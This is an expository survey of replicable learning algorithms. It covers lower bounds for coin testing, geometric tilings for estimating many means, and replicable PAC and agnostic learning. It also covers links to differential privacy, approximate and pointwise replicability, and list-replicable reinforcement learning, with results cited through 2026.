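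5. Suppose the learner has lists of length L. The outputs that it returns with probability above 1/(L + 1) divide the sphere into overlapping open sets, none of which contains two opposite points. At least (r + 2)/2 of these sets share a point, so L is at least (r + 2)/2.

If a set of lists of +1s and −1s has only r independent differences, it contains at most 2^r different lists. An infinite class contains arbitrarily many different hypotheses, so r has no upper limit and neither does L.

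For thresholds with 1,024 cutoffs, r is 1,023, because two neighbouring cutoffs disagree on just one reading. An agnostic learner therefore needs a list of at least 513 hypotheses when α is small enough, whereas a list of two is enough when the data are error-free.

Chase and colleagues suggested two ways to relax the definition. One is to assume that the best hypothesis in the class has a small loss, at most γ. Blondal and colleagues proved that this doesn't help, because for every γ above zero, only finite classes have a fixed positive level.

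The proof dilutes the data. Suppose a learner works for an infinite class whenever the best loss is at most 1%. Choose a reading and a label on which infinitely many hypotheses agree, for example 160 and "at risk". Take any data source, however full of errors, and replace each example, with probability 99%, by this fixed one. Every hypothesis that labels 160 "at risk" has a loss of at most 1% on the diluted data, so the learner's guarantee applies.

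Only the 1% of examples from the original data distinguish these hypotheses, so if the learner's excess error on the diluted data is at most 0.01α, its excess error on the original data is at most α. The learner would therefore be stable on all distributions for an infinite class, which Chase and colleagues had ruled out.

### A level that depends on the permitted error

The other relaxation lets the level of stability depend on α. In 2025, Blondal and colleagues, and independently Hopkins and Moran, proved that a class can be learned under this relaxation exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite, as before. To rule out classes with infinite Littlestone dimension, Blondal and colleagues use the argument about lists and jumps described above. Hopkins and Moran take any replicable learner that does better than random guessing, boost its accuracy, and convert it into a private learner,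 which Alon and colleagues proved cannot exist for these classes.

For finite Littlestone dimension, Blondal and colleagues run the tournament learner of Bun and colleagues on agnostic data as if the data had no errors. With some small probability, every example in the sample agrees with a nearly optimal hypothesis, and the learner returns its usual heavy hitter, as it would on error-free data. If the best hypothesis errs on 10% of patients, a sample of 100 examples agrees with it completely about once in 38,000 attempts.

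If even the best hypothesis has a loss of 2/3 or more, this approach is unnecessary, because either labelling everyone "at risk" or labelling everyone "safe" must have a loss of at most 1/2. The full learner chooses at random between these two constant classifiers and the output of the tournament learner, with probability 1/3 each. Most of its outputs may be inaccurate, but the definition of global stability used here allows this.

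Hopkins and Moran do not rely on the labels in the sample to be correct. Their learner ignores them at first:

1. Draw samples and remove the labels.
2. Label each sample in every way that the class allows, and run a stable learner for error-free data on each labelled version.
3. Keep only the classifiers that recur often across samples and have a low error on fresh labelled data.
4. Return one of them at random.

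One of the labelled versions in step 2 always matches the best hypothesis, so its heavy hitter is very likely to survive step 3. For thresholds on a finite line, 100 different readings have only 101 possible labellings, so guessing the right one is far more likely than finding 100 labels without an error. In general, the number of labellings of n points is at most about n to the power of the VC dimension. Because classifiers must recur often, the number of survivors doesn't grow when the laboratory wants a smaller chance of failure.

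This gives much higher levels of stability. Hopkins and Moran prove that log(1/η) can be as small as a polynomial in d plus a constant times v · log(d/α), where η is the stability level, v the VC dimension and d the Littlestone dimension. Halving α therefore adds only a fixed number of bits, proportional to v, to the shared seed that laboratories need to replicate more than half the time.

In the construction of Blondal and colleagues, log(1/η) is a little more than twice the tournament learner's sample size. That sample size is proportional to 1/α, so halving α roughly doubles the number of bits. Hopkins and Moran describe this bound as exponential in the Littlestone dimension d plus a polynomial in 1/α, but it is doubly exponential in d if we use the sample size that Bun and colleagues state. For d = 3 and α = 0.1, the bound is nearly three quadrillion bits.

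## What does exact replication cost in data and computing time?

A laboratory needs about 130 flips to tell a coin with heads probability 0.4 from one with heads probability 0.6 and be right 99% of the time. Suppose two laboratories must also give the same answer as each other at every bias in between, and they share a random seed that picks a cutoff uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6. Each then needs about 800 flips to agree 90% of the time on the worst coin, and about 80,000 to agree 99% of the time. Cutting the rate of disagreement by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as much data, and Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that no other way of using the seed improves this scaling.

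### The lower bound for one coin

Let the two biases be 1/2 − τ and 1/2 + τ, with τ below 1/4. Suppose an algorithm flips the coin m times, errs with probability at most 1/16 at either bias, and has failure rate ρ on every coin whose bias lies between them.

1. Fix a seed, and let Acc(p) be the probability of reporting "high" at bias p under that seed. The error at the lower bias averages at most 1/16 over seeds, so it exceeds 1/4 for at most a quarter of them. The same holds at the upper bias. For at least half of all seeds, then, Acc is at most 1/4 at the lower end and at least 3/4 at the upper end.

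2. Under each of these good seeds, Acc must climb from 1/3 to 2/3 somewhere in between. As in the proof without a seed, the climb covers a stretch of biases at least 1/(9√m) wide, where two runs disagree with probability at least 4/9.

3. Draw the coin's bias uniformly from the whole range, which is 2τ wide. It lands in the bad stretch with probability at least 1/(18τ√m). Two runs with a good seed therefore disagree with probability at least 2/(81τ√m).

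4. Since at least half of the seeds are good, the overall probability of disagreement is at least 1/(81τ√m). It is also at most ρ, because ρ bounds the failure rate on every coin. So m is at least 1/(6561τ²ρ²).

Different seeds can put their bad stretches in different places, but every good seed has one, and averaging over biases counts them all.

The constant in the lower bound is loose. For τ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the proof shows only that about 150 flips are necessary, far below the 80,000 that the random cutoff uses. But up to logarithmic factors, 1/(τ²ρ²) flips are also enough, so the rate is right. Without replication, the task takes on the order of log(1/δ)/τ² flips, where δ is the permitted chance of error, so replication multiplies the number of flips by about 1/ρ². The bound also applies to estimating an average to within less than τ, because a laboratory can solve the coin problem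 by checking whether its estimate is above 1/2.

### Stopping early

A laboratory needs this many flips if it fixes the number in advance. *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2024) showed that if the laboratory may stop early, the average number of flips grows only in proportion to 1/ρ. The laboratory first draws its cutoff, then flips until the coin's bias is clearly on one side of it. If the bias is at distance x from the cutoff, this takes on the order of 1/x² flips. The random cutoff makes every distance up to about τ roughly equally likely, and the laboratory can give up once x is clearly below ρτ, which happens with probability about ρ. The average of 1/x² over the remaining distances is about 1/(ρτ²). An unlucky run still takes about 1/(ρτ)² flips.

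The same paper extends this saving to any replicable procedure and shows how to make ordinary statistical tests replicable. Suppose a test accepts with probability at most 1/3 in one case and at least 2/3 in the other. Each run on fresh data is then a flip of a biased coin, and the laboratory only has to determine replicably whether the probability of "accept" is at most 1/3 or at least 2/3.

Testing for rare events takes fewer samples than the basic bound suggests. Distinguishing a bias of at most p₀ from one of at least q₀, both below 1/2, takes a fixed sample of about q₀/((q₀ − p₀)²ρ²) flips, up to logarithmic factors. If a side effect affects either 1% or 2% of patients, the numerator is 0.02, so the laboratory needs about a fiftieth as many patients as it would if the numerator were 1.

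### Many averages and the walls between cells

For N coins, a point in N-dimensional space describes all the biases. Under a fixed seed, the algorithm's favoured outputs divide this space into cells. Two runs tend to disagree when the biases lie in a layer about 1/√m thick along any wall between cells, just as they did near the single crossing point for one coin. If the walls have area A per unit of volume, these layers fill about A/√m of the space. This share can be at most about ρ, so m must be at least on the order of A²/ρ².

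The amount of unavoidable wall depends on the accuracy required. If the list of N estimates must be within straight-line distance ε of the list of true biases, a cell can be at most 2ε across. A ball has the smallest surface for a given volume, so A is at least on the order of N/ε. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that replication takes about N²/(ε²ρ²) samples, where one sample is one flip of every coin. Ordinary estimation takes about N/ε². The result also holds for estimating the means of Gaussian distributions. *Stability is Stable* had raised the question of whether a number of samples proportional to N would be enough for that problem.

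Cubic cells have more wall area than necessary. A cube that measures ε between opposite corners has sides of length ε/√N, and cubes of side s have N/s units of wall area per unit of volume. This gives A = N^(3/2)/ε, so the amount of data needed is about N³/(ε²ρ²). Mathematicians have known since the 1950s how to fill space with rounder cells whose wall area is within a constant factor of the minimum.

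Any such tiling gives a replicable algorithm. The laboratory estimates all the means, uses the seed to rotate and shift the result at random, and rounds it to the cell it lands in. The shift serves the same purpose as the random offset for a single average. The rotation is needed because two laboratories' estimates may differ exactly in the direction of the nearest cell wall. After a random rotation, only about 1/√N of the difference lies in that direction, which reduces the data needed by a factor of N.

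If each coin's estimate only has to be within ε of its own bias, cells can be about √N times as wide, because a random rotation spreads the rounding error fairly evenly over the coins. The number of samples needed falls to about N/(ε²ρ²), up to logarithmic factors, and the paper proves a matching lower bound. Rounding 20 coins separately would require a failure rate of ρ/20 for each, and so 400 times as many flips per coin as for a single coin with failure rate ρ. Rounding them together takes about 20 times as many, ignoring constants and logarithms.

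### Good tilings are slow to use

For all known tilings with near-minimal walls, finding the cell that contains a given point takes time exponential in N. The best fast alternative, a lattice that Daniele Micciancio described in 2004, improves on cubes only by a factor of about log N/log log N. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm that uses slightly fewer than N³ samples for the straight-line version of the problem, though N² are enough in principle.

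The proof that replication requires walls also shows why this gap is hard to close. An algorithm that replicates on most biases defines a tiling. We can find a point's cell by simulating coins with the biases given by that point, running the algorithm several times with one good seed, and taking the most common output. A fast replicable estimator that used much less data would therefore give a fast tiling with less wall, and nobody had found such a tiling when the paper appeared in 2024.

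Impagliazzo and colleagues had met the same trade-off with halfspaces. Their learner rounds a vector to a cell, and with foam-like cells of small surface area the data grow with the dimension d as d^(10/9), but the rounding takes exponential time. With boxes, the learner runs in polynomial time and the data grow as d^(15/4). (Learners that first project the data to a few dimensions avoid this growth.)

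There are ways around the obstacle for laboratories with some extra freedom:

- They can do the slow work once. After a computation that takes exponential time and space, a stored decision tree locates any later point in polynomial time.
- They can choose which coin to flip next. If each of the N coins gets a failure rate of ρ/N and the laboratory stops early, a coin costs on the order of N/ρ flips on average, so all of them together cost N²/ρ. With fixed sample sizes the same plan would cost N³/ρ². This works in polynomial time for any N tasks with fast replicable algorithms.
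- They can ask for less. An epidemiologist with tests for 1,000 diseases may only want ten whose prevalence is within ε of the highest. For K such diseases out of N, about N^(4/3)K^(2/3)/(ρ²ε²) individual tests are enough. Here N^(4/3)K^(2/3) is about 46,000, compared with an N² of one million.

### Joint replication of other tasks

The saving from rounding coins together is an instance of a general theorem. Suppose k analyses each have a replicable algorithm that uses n samples. If the laboratory runs them side by side, their failure rates add up, so each needs a failure rate of ρ/k and the total number of samples grows as nk². *Stability is Stable* asked whether about nk samples would be enough, and Banihashem and colleagues proved that they are, provided all the analyses are known in advance.

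The first step is to make each algorithm perfectly generalizing, with ε set to about ρ/√k, which takes about n/ε² = nk/ρ² samples. The deviations of the k algorithms partly cancel, so the combined algorithm has a parameter of about √k · ε = ρ instead of kε. Correlated sampling then draws the whole list of answers at once. Two laboratories may still disagree on some seeds, but their disagreements about different analyses tend to happen on the same seeds.

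If problems arrive one by one and depend on earlier answers, the laboratory has to commit to each answer before it sees the next problem. It can't coordinate the failures in this way, so the amount of data needed returns to the order of nk². When the problems are fixed, the theorem also reduces the data needed for a step in replicable reinforcement learning, in which an agent has to find a nearly optimal action in each of k situations. Combining k replicable algorithms directly takes k² times as much data as one situation, while the joint method takes only about k times as much.

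### Classification when the data contain errors

The lower bound for coins carries over to agnostic learning. Suppose a class can label d points in every possible way, and each point's label is a coin flip with its own unknown bias. An accurate learner must find the more common label for most of the strongly biased points. *Stability is Stable* proves that doing this replicably requires nearly d flips of each coin, so the learner needs about d² examples, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for every class of VC dimension d at a fixed small error. A learner that doesn't have to be replicable needs a number of examples proportional to d.

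The proof measures how closely the learner's guesses follow the chance fluctuations in its data, without using geometry. Suppose the d coins have random biases and each is flipped m times. For an accurate algorithm, the total correlation between its guesses and the fluctuations in its own sample is at least 0.35d on average. With a fresh sample from the same coins, the correlation is at most about 2√(dm) in size. Once a replicable algorithm is made perfectly generalizing, its guesses cannot correlate much more with its own sample than with a fresh one. So √(dm), and therefore m, must be at least on the order of d.

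For a finite class H, the paper also gives a replicable agnostic learner that uses about log²|H|/(α²ρ²) examples, up to logarithmic factors, where α is the permitted excess error. When H consists of all labellings of d points, log|H| is proportional to d, so the dependence on the size of the class is nearly optimal.

### Classification with error-free data

In the realizable setting, the learner from *Stability is Stable* needs about log²|H|/(αρ²) examples. Banihashem and colleagues removed the permitted chance of error, β, from this term, so lowering β adds only log(1/β)/α examples. Until 2026, the only lower bound was the one for ordinary learning, which is proportional to log|H|. The argument about coins doesn't apply here because it relies on small changes in the data source being hard to notice. With error-free data, a single example between two cutoffs rules one of them out.

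In February 2026, Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues proved in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* that some classes need nearly (log|H|)^(3/2)/α examples. Their hard problem can be pictured as d dials, each with k positions. On every dial, a block of half the positions, rounded down, has the label 1, and the learner must find where each block starts. For example, on a dial with positions 0 to 6, a block that starts at 5 covers positions 5, 6 and 0. Each example shows a random position on a random dial, with its label. There are kᵈ hypotheses, so log|H| is d log k.

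Without replication, d/α examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. They give the learner about 1/α positions on each dial, so it can place the start of each block with a small enough error. The proof that replication requires more examples has three steps.

1. Fix a seed with which the learner has an accurate favoured output for at least 99% of the hypotheses. Choose a random hypothesis, and obtain a neighbour by moving each of its d blocks one position back, one position forward, or not at all, at random. A sample can reveal the move on a given dial only if it contains one of the four positions at the ends of the block. If k is a large enough multiple of n/d, where n is the sample size, the sample contains none of these positions on most dials. The proof therefore matches each sample with a neighbour that moves only where the sample cannot reveal it. The learner sees the same labelled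 data in both cases and returns the same output. It follows that at least 96% of random pairs of neighbours have the same favoured output.

2. Now group the hypotheses by favoured output. In at least one group, 96% of all moves from a member to a neighbour must stay inside the group, and this forces the group to be large. If the group were a box, its sides would have to be on the order of d positions long, because a move leaves the box as soon as any one of the d blocks crosses a side. Such a box has about dᵈ members. A ball with a radius on the order of d also keeps most moves inside, but has only about (√d)ᵈ members, ignoring constant factors per dimension. Larsen and colleagues prove, using the eigenvalues of the network of neighbours, that no group can be much smaller than this.

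3. All members of the group share one output, and it has error at most α for each of them. Any two members therefore disagree on at most a fraction 2α of all positions, which limits the group to (6αk)ᵈ members. So αk must be at least on the order of √d/log d. Since k is on the order of n/d, the sample size n must be at least on the order of d^(3/2)/(α log d).

The exponent of 3/2 comes from the same difference between balls and boxes as in the tilings. If boxes were the best possible groups, the bound would be close to d²/α. With the constants in the proof, the bound exceeds d/α only when d is above about 10¹⁷, so the theorem matters for how the bound grows with d.

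A better analysis of the dials could not raise the exponent, because Larsen and colleagues give a learner for this problem that uses about d^(3/2)/(ρα) examples, up to logarithmic factors. It estimates where each block starts, puts all kᵈ hypotheses in a shared random order and returns the first one that is close enough to the estimates. On each dial, that hypothesis is equally likely to lie towards the other laboratory's estimate or away from it, so the d differences mostly cancel and their sum grows only as √d.

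As of February 2026, this left a gap for finite classes between exponents of 3/2 and 2 on log|H|. If log|H| is 10,000, the two bounds differ by a factor of 100. The researchers were undecided about which exponent is right, but they cautiously conjectured that every finite class can be learned replicably with a number of samples proportional to 1/ρ, rather than the 1/ρ² in the known general bound.

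These bounds concern the hardest class of a given size, and some large classes need much less data. For thresholds on t points, Banihashem and colleagues list a bound that grows with t only as (log* t)³, where log* is the very slowly growing function from the bounds for private learners. With 2⁶⁴ points, (log* t)³ is 125, while log²|H| is about 4,096. For classes of Littlestone dimension d, including infinite ones, their bound grows as d¹².

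### Which fast learners can be made replicable?

Even with enough data, a replicable learner may be too slow to use. "Fast" here means running in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Kalavasis and colleagues collected the known relations between fast replicable learners and other kinds of fast learner, and added several new ones. The table also includes a 2026 result on parities.

| Other kind of learner | Does a fast one give a fast replicable one? | Does a fast replicable one give a fast one of this kind? |
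|---|---|---|
| Statistical-query | Yes | No |
| Approximately private | No, if suitable public-key encryption is secure | Yes |
| Purely private | Only partly: the known conversion can take exponential time | No |
| Online | No, under strong cryptographic assumptions | No, if one-way functions exist |

A statistical-query learner queries averages, such as the share of patients who have a reading above 150 and are at risk, instead of individual examples. It works with any answers within a given tolerance. Impagliazzo and colleagues make such a learner replicable by rounding the answer to each query to a randomly shifted grid and dividing the allowed failure rate among the queries.

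Learning parities is the standard example of a problem that statistical queries cannot solve efficiently. A parity rule labels a string of d bits by whether the number of ones in a secret subset of its positions is odd. Two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings, so averages reveal almost nothing about which rule is right. Individual examples are far more useful because each gives a linear equation for the secret subset. If all strings are equally likely, a few more than d examples almost always leave only one solution, so two laboratories that solve the equations get the same rule.

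With other distributions, several rules may fit. Suppose nearly all strings come from a subspace, a set that contains the sum of any two of its members, and one string outside it has probability 1/m. A sample of m strings leaves out that string about 37% of the time, so the strings in two such samples generate the same subspace only about 53% of the time. Choosing the sample size at random doesn't solve the problem, because for some distributions two samples almost never generate the same subspace at any size up to 2^(√d − 1).

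Kalavasis and colleagues found a way to convert replicable learners for uniformly random strings into learners for certain other distributions. It is fast when a shallow decision tree can compute the probability of each string, but it can take exponential time in general. In 2026, *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* gave a fast replicable learner for all distributions:

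1. Go through the sample and collect examples that are linearly independent, until no further example can be added. Set this group aside, and repeat with the remaining examples until none are left.
2. For each subspace, count how many of the groups generate it.
3. Use the seed to draw a threshold, discard the subspaces whose count is too low, and keep the largest of the others.
4. Use the seed to choose a random parity rule among those that fit every example in this subspace.

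A rare string can appear in only a few groups, so it rarely affects which subspace is chosen. With high probability, the counts from two samples of m examples differ by at most about √m for all subspaces at once. The threshold is drawn from a much wider range, so it is unlikely to fall between two such counts. The learner needs error-free data, but learning parities from data with arbitrary errors is computationally hard even when replication is not required.

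Online learning and replicable learning both require a finite Littlestone dimension, but they differ in computing time. Kalavasis and colleagues prove this with a class that Avrim Blum introduced in 1994. Each hypothesis corresponds to a long sequence of labeled strings. Later strings and their labels are easy to compute from any string in the sequence, but earlier labels are hard to predict. An online adversary can show the strings from last to first, so a fast learner can only guess the labels. A learner with a random sample can compute forward from the earliest string it has seen, and few new examples will come before that string. To replicate a result, two laboratories use a replicable quantile estimate to agree on a position near the start of the sequence, then compute forward to it. They reach the same string even if their samples have no strings in common.

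Kalavasis and colleagues cite a class that has a fast online learner but, under strong cryptographic assumptions, no fast approximately private learner. Under the same assumptions, it has no fast replicable learner either, because a replicable learner can be converted quickly into an approximately private one.

For pure differential privacy, they give a conversion to replicability whose running time is polynomial in 1/ρ and in the accuracy and confidence parameters. The running time is exponential in the representation dimension, which determines which classes have purely private learners. No general conversion back exists, because some classes with fast replicable learners, such as the class of rules that single out one point, have infinite representation dimension. The 2026 paper on parities adds a limit for classes that do have fast purely private learners. Its parity learner needs only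 about log(1/β)/α extra examples to reduce the chance of error to β. Unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which researchers consider unlikely, no general fast conversion to pure privacy can keep the number of extra examples this low.

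## What changes if the two outputs need not be identical?

If two laboratories each flip the same coin many times, the fractions of heads they report will almost always be close but rarely identical. They would not need a shared random seed if close outputs were enough.

The one-half limit arises because an algorithm that must return identical outputs has to jump from one favoured output to another as the bias changes. If the outputs only have to be close, the estimate can change gradually with the bias. Hopkins and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on approximate replicability that two estimates within α of the truth are within 2α of each other. Any accurate procedure for a task with a single right answer therefore already meets the weaker standard of returning close outputs.

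A second laboratory can check such a result by repeating the measurement and comparing the numbers. But close estimates don't guarantee the same decision when the decision depends on the exact value. If a regulator approves a drug when the estimated response rate is at least 0.5, estimates of 0.499 and 0.501 lead to opposite decisions. The decision has only two possible outcomes, so without a shared seed there is again a response rate at which two laboratories agree only half the time.

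### Classifiers that agree on most patients

Chase and colleagues proposed the general version in 2023 as a direction for future work: choose a distance between predictors, and ask that dist(A(S), A(S′)) is usually small. For classifiers, a natural distance is the share of the population that two rules label differently. Hopkins and colleagues use it to define approximate replicability, but with a shared seed r. An algorithm is (ρ, γ)-approximately replicable if, for every distribution D,

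Pr over S, S′, r [ Pr over x [A(S; r)(x) ≠ A(S′; r)(x)] > γ ] < ρ.

With ρ = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, two hospitals that train with the same seed get rules that differ on at most 2% of patients, at least 95% of the time.

When the data are error-free, accuracy alone nearly ensures that the two outputs are close, because two rules that each err on at most 1% of patients can differ on at most 2%. Accuracy doesn't ensure this when the data are noisy. If every label is a fair coin flip, all classifiers have loss 1/2, so two optimal ones may disagree about every patient. The definition applies to such distributions too, even for a learner that is only guaranteed to be accurate on error-free data.

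Agnostic learning still needs the shared seed. If every patient has the same reading, two rules agree about everybody or nobody, and the problem is the original coin. Hopkins and colleagues prove that the seed is necessary even when patients are split evenly between two readings and the rules may disagree about one of them:

1. Draw a square whose two coordinates are the probabilities that patients with the first and the second reading are at risk.
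2. For each of the four ways to label the two readings, mark the region where the learner returns that labelling at least 10% of the time. Some labelling always has probability at least 25%, so the four regions cover the square.
3. On each side of the square, one reading has a certain label, and an accurate learner almost always gets it right. By the Poincaré–Miranda theorem, two regions with opposite labellings, such as "safe, safe" and "at risk, at risk", must then share a point.
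4. At that point, two runs disagree about both readings at least 2% of the time, which is more than the 1% that the theorem allows.

A second hospital can test approximate replication by running both rules on fresh patients, without knowing who is actually at risk. If the rules differed on more than 1% of patients, the chance of seeing no disagreements among 300 patients would be less than 5%. But the overall rate doesn't show which patients the rules disagree on. The two hospitals could give opposite labels to every patient in a group that makes up 1% of patients and still meet a 2% limit on disagreement.

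### One patient at a time

Pointwise replicability protects such a group. It requires that for every distribution D and every fixed point x,

Pr over S, S′, r [A(S; r)(x) ≠ A(S′; r)(x)] ≤ ρ.

Hopkins and colleagues modelled this on private prediction, in which an algorithm answers a query without revealing its classifier. If ρ is 1%, both hospitals give any given patient the same answer at least 99% of the time, even if that patient's reading never occurs in the population that supplied the data. Because the guarantee applies to each patient separately, the hospitals may still disagree on ten of every 1,000 patients on average, and their classifiers may almost never be identical.

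Their learner starts from an ordinary one that need not replicate at all.

1. Train the ordinary learner on T separate batches of data.
2. For each reading, find the share of the T resulting rules that say "at risk".
3. Use the seed to draw a separate cutoff between 0 and 1 for each reading, and label the reading "at risk" if its share reaches the cutoff.

For any one reading, the two hospitals' shares differ by at most 1/√(2T) on average, so the chance that the shared cutoff falls between them is also at most 1/√(2T). With 200 batches, the hospitals disagree about a given patient at most 5% of the time, and with 5,000 batches, at most 1%. A majority vote would do worse on a reading for which the rules split evenly.

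Averaged over the cutoffs, the final rule's loss equals the average loss of the T rules. In a particular run, however, its loss can be much higher if a few readings are very common. An earlier version of the paper had an error in this step, and an anonymous reviewer supplied a counterexample. Suppose half of all patients have a reading of 145, the other half have 160, and everyone is at risk. The class contains only two rules, each of which wrongly calls one of the readings "safe". Both have loss 1/2, so each wins about half of the batches, and both readings get a share near 50%. About a quarter of the time, both cutoffs are above these shares, and the final rule calls everyone safe.

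The corrected learner first identifies the common readings and uses a replicable coin test to choose a label for each. The other readings are each so rare that their errors average out.

A pointwise guarantee implies an approximate one. If two hospitals disagree about each patient at most 0.1% of the time, their rules differ on at most 0.1% of patients on average. By Markov's inequality, they then differ on more than 2% of patients at most 5% of the time.

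A second hospital that has the seed can retrain and check the answer for any patient it chose beforehand. It cannot expect the two classifier files to match, and someone who has both may well find a patient on whom they differ. The guarantee doesn't cover that patient, because the choice depends on the seed and the data. If the hospitals want agreement on k patients at once, all chosen beforehand, the simplest plan is to divide ρ by k, which takes about k² times as much data.

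### The exact price of pointwise agreement

For a class of VC dimension d, Hopkins and colleagues needed about d/(ρ²α²) + 1/(ρ²α⁴) examples in the agnostic setting, up to logarithmic factors. The second term comes from labelling the common readings, and they asked whether it is necessary. Zhang (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning*, showed that it isn't. The October 2026 version of the paper proves that the optimal number of examples is, up to constant factors,

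d/(ρ²α²) + log(1/β)/α²,

where α is the permitted excess error, β the probability of exceeding it and ρ the disagreement rate. For d = 10 and α = 0.01, the term that Zhang removed is a thousand times as large as the first one.

The theorem covers every class of VC dimension at least 1 on a finite or countable domain, with α, β and ρ all below 1/10. The learner may be improper and can use a seed of any length and any amount of computing time.

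The replication requirement affects only the first term. With d = 10 and ρ = 5%, d/ρ² is 4,000, while log(1/β) is below 14 even if β is one in a million. Making a bad classifier extremely unlikely therefore adds very little to the total.

For the lower bound, Zhang considers two hard cases. In the first, d points are equally common, and the labels of each point lean slightly one way. The learner has to find most of these leanings and also replicate when the labels are closer to balanced. As with a single coin, this takes on the order of 1/(ρ²α²) examples of each point, and examples of one point give no information about the others. In the second, every patient has the same reading, and finding the more common label with error probability β takes about log(1/β)/α² examples. Both cases exist in every class of VC dimension d.

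The hard part of matching this bound is turning the vote shares into one accurate classifier. Separate cutoffs can produce an inaccurate one, as the two readings above show. The learner could try several sets of cutoffs and keep the best, but if two sets nearly tie, switching between them might change many patients' labels at once. Zhang avoids both problems as follows.

1. Train many ordinary learners and compute the vote shares.
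2. Use fresh data to estimate which way each reading's labels lean, and shift its share in that direction.
3. Use the seed to place each reading at a random position on a circle of circumference 1. Give it an arc as long as its share, and let all the readings travel once around the circle at the same speed. A reading has the label "at risk" while it is inside its arc.
4. Choose one moment of the journey, and return the labels at that moment.

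Each reading is labelled "at risk" for a fraction of the journey exactly equal to its share. The loss averaged over the whole journey therefore equals the average loss of a rule that labels each reading "at risk" with probability equal to its share. To choose the moment, the learner measures the loss on fresh data throughout the journey and keeps a running total of this average plus a small allowance, minus the current loss. Whenever the total is rising to a new high, the current loss on those data is at most the average plus the allowance.

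The seed picks one of these moments at random, favoring moments when the record rises quickly. A small change in the data changes the record only slightly, so two laboratories rarely give the same patient different labels. The running total counts only readings whose labels are hard to decide. For the other readings, the shifted shares keep the error low at every moment.

Finally, the learner uses fresh data to compare the result with an ordinary classifier, and switches to that classifier if the result is clearly worse. The switch is so rare that it hardly affects replication, and including this step keeps β out of the term that grows with 1/ρ².

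### Why the VC dimension is enough

Exact replication requires a finite Littlestone dimension, while pointwise and approximate replication require only a finite VC dimension, which ordinary learning also requires. For example, the class of thresholds with rational cutoffs has VC dimension 1 but no exactly replicable learner. Zhang gives a proper pointwise learner for every class of VC dimension 1 on a countable domain, using on the order of (1/ρ² + log(1/β))/α² examples.

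The impossibility proof for exact replication shows that the learner's behaviour must change at some place on the line, and that a long enough line has too many places where this could happen. Pointwise replicability doesn't require two hospitals' learners to change at the same place, so their cutoffs may almost always differ, as long as a given patient's reading rarely lies between them.

Hopkins and colleagues give a proper approximate learner for thresholds on the real line, an uncountable domain, that uses about 1/γ² + 1/(ρ²α²) examples. They also give a pointwise learner for any class of finite VC dimension on any domain. It draws one cutoff for all readings instead of one for each, so a finite seed is enough. Because a single cutoff may produce a bad rule, the learner builds on the order of 1/α candidate rules, up to logarithmic factors, and replicably selects a good one. It needs about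 d/(ρ⁴α⁷) examples.

By contrast, requiring only that the *distributions* of the two outputs be close in total variation does not make thresholds learnable.

### Identical classifiers from a shared pool of data

Hopkins and colleagues also consider a relaxation that keeps exact equality but lets the two runs share some data. An algorithm is ρ-semi-replicable if, for every distribution,

Pr over U, S, S′, r [A(S; U, r) = A(S′; U, r)] ≥ 1 − ρ,

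where U is a sample of unlabelled points that both runs use. For instance, two hospitals might use the same public registry of 1,000 blood readings that doesn't record who was at risk.

On an infinite line, two laboratories had no common way to choose a grid that suited the population, but the registry provides one. Thresholds can label 1,000 readings in at most 1,001 ways, so the hospitals take one rule for each labelling and choose among these rules with a replicable learner for finite classes. With enough shared readings, at least one of the rules is almost as good as the best cutoff on the whole line. The same method works for every class of finite VC dimension.

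The method needs about d/α shared points and d²/(ρ²α²) labelled examples. Every class of VC dimension d needs that many labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, however large the registry is. Every class with infinite Littlestone dimension needs at least on the order of 1/α shared points, even if those points are labelled. The registry can't replace the seed, because it contains no randomness if all patients have the same reading.

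The table gives the leading terms for agnostic learning when d is large, without constants and logarithms.

| Relaxation | Shared by both runs | What has to match with probability 1 − ρ | Fresh labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | seed | the label of any one fixed patient | d/(ρ²α²) |
| Approximate | seed | the labels of all but a fraction γ of patients | d/(γ²α²) |
| Semi-replicable | seed and about d/α unlabelled points | the whole classifier | d²/(ρ²α²) |

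A semi-replicable result is the easiest of the three to verify, since a second hospital can retrain and check whether it gets an identical classifier. But the first hospital has to keep the registry and be allowed to share it. The check is also weaker evidence that the result would hold on independent data, because an unrepresentative registry would affect both hospitals in the same way.

### Short lists in reinforcement learning

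In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by moving between states for H steps, choosing an action at each step and collecting rewards. A policy specifies the action for every state and step. With 10 states, 3 actions and H = 20, there are about 10⁹⁵ policies, and many may be nearly equally good. In *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask for algorithms whose results almost always come from a short list that depends only on the environment, even though the runs share no seed.

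They distinguish two kinds of list. In the weak form, the list contains the policies the algorithm may return. In the strong form, each entry is a whole execution trace, the sequence of policies the agent tries while learning, together with the final one. The strong form matters in clinical trials, for example, where the policies tried along the way affect patients.

For S states and A actions, the weak list has on the order of S²AH² entries and the strong list on the order of S³AH³. Ignoring constants, that is about 120,000 policies for the weak list in the example and 24 million traces for the strong list. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a weak list must have on the order of SAH entries if the algorithm must be sufficiently accurate and reliable. Their formula gives at least 140 in the example.

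Ordinary algorithms can do far worse because they choose whichever action has the highest estimated value. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, two actions are so close in value that no realistic amount of data can separate them. The choice at each step then depends on sampling noise, and the algorithm may return any of 2²⁰ policies, more than a million.

The new planner goes through the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one whose estimated value is within a tolerance of the best estimate. It draws the tolerance at random once and uses it for all states and steps. In the example with nearly equal actions, it almost always takes the first action at every step.

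In general, estimation errors can change the policy only if the tolerance is very close to one of the true gaps between an action's value and the best value. There are at most SAH such gaps, so the policy changes at most SAH times as the tolerance increases. If a simulator lets the agent sample any state directly, this gives a list of at most SAH + 1 policies.

Without a simulator, the agent can't estimate values in states it rarely reaches, so the algorithm ignores states whose probability of being reached falls below a second random cutoff. Raising this cutoff can only remove states, so there are at most SH + 1 versions of the reduced environment. Multiplying this by the number of policies for each version bounds the size of the weak list.

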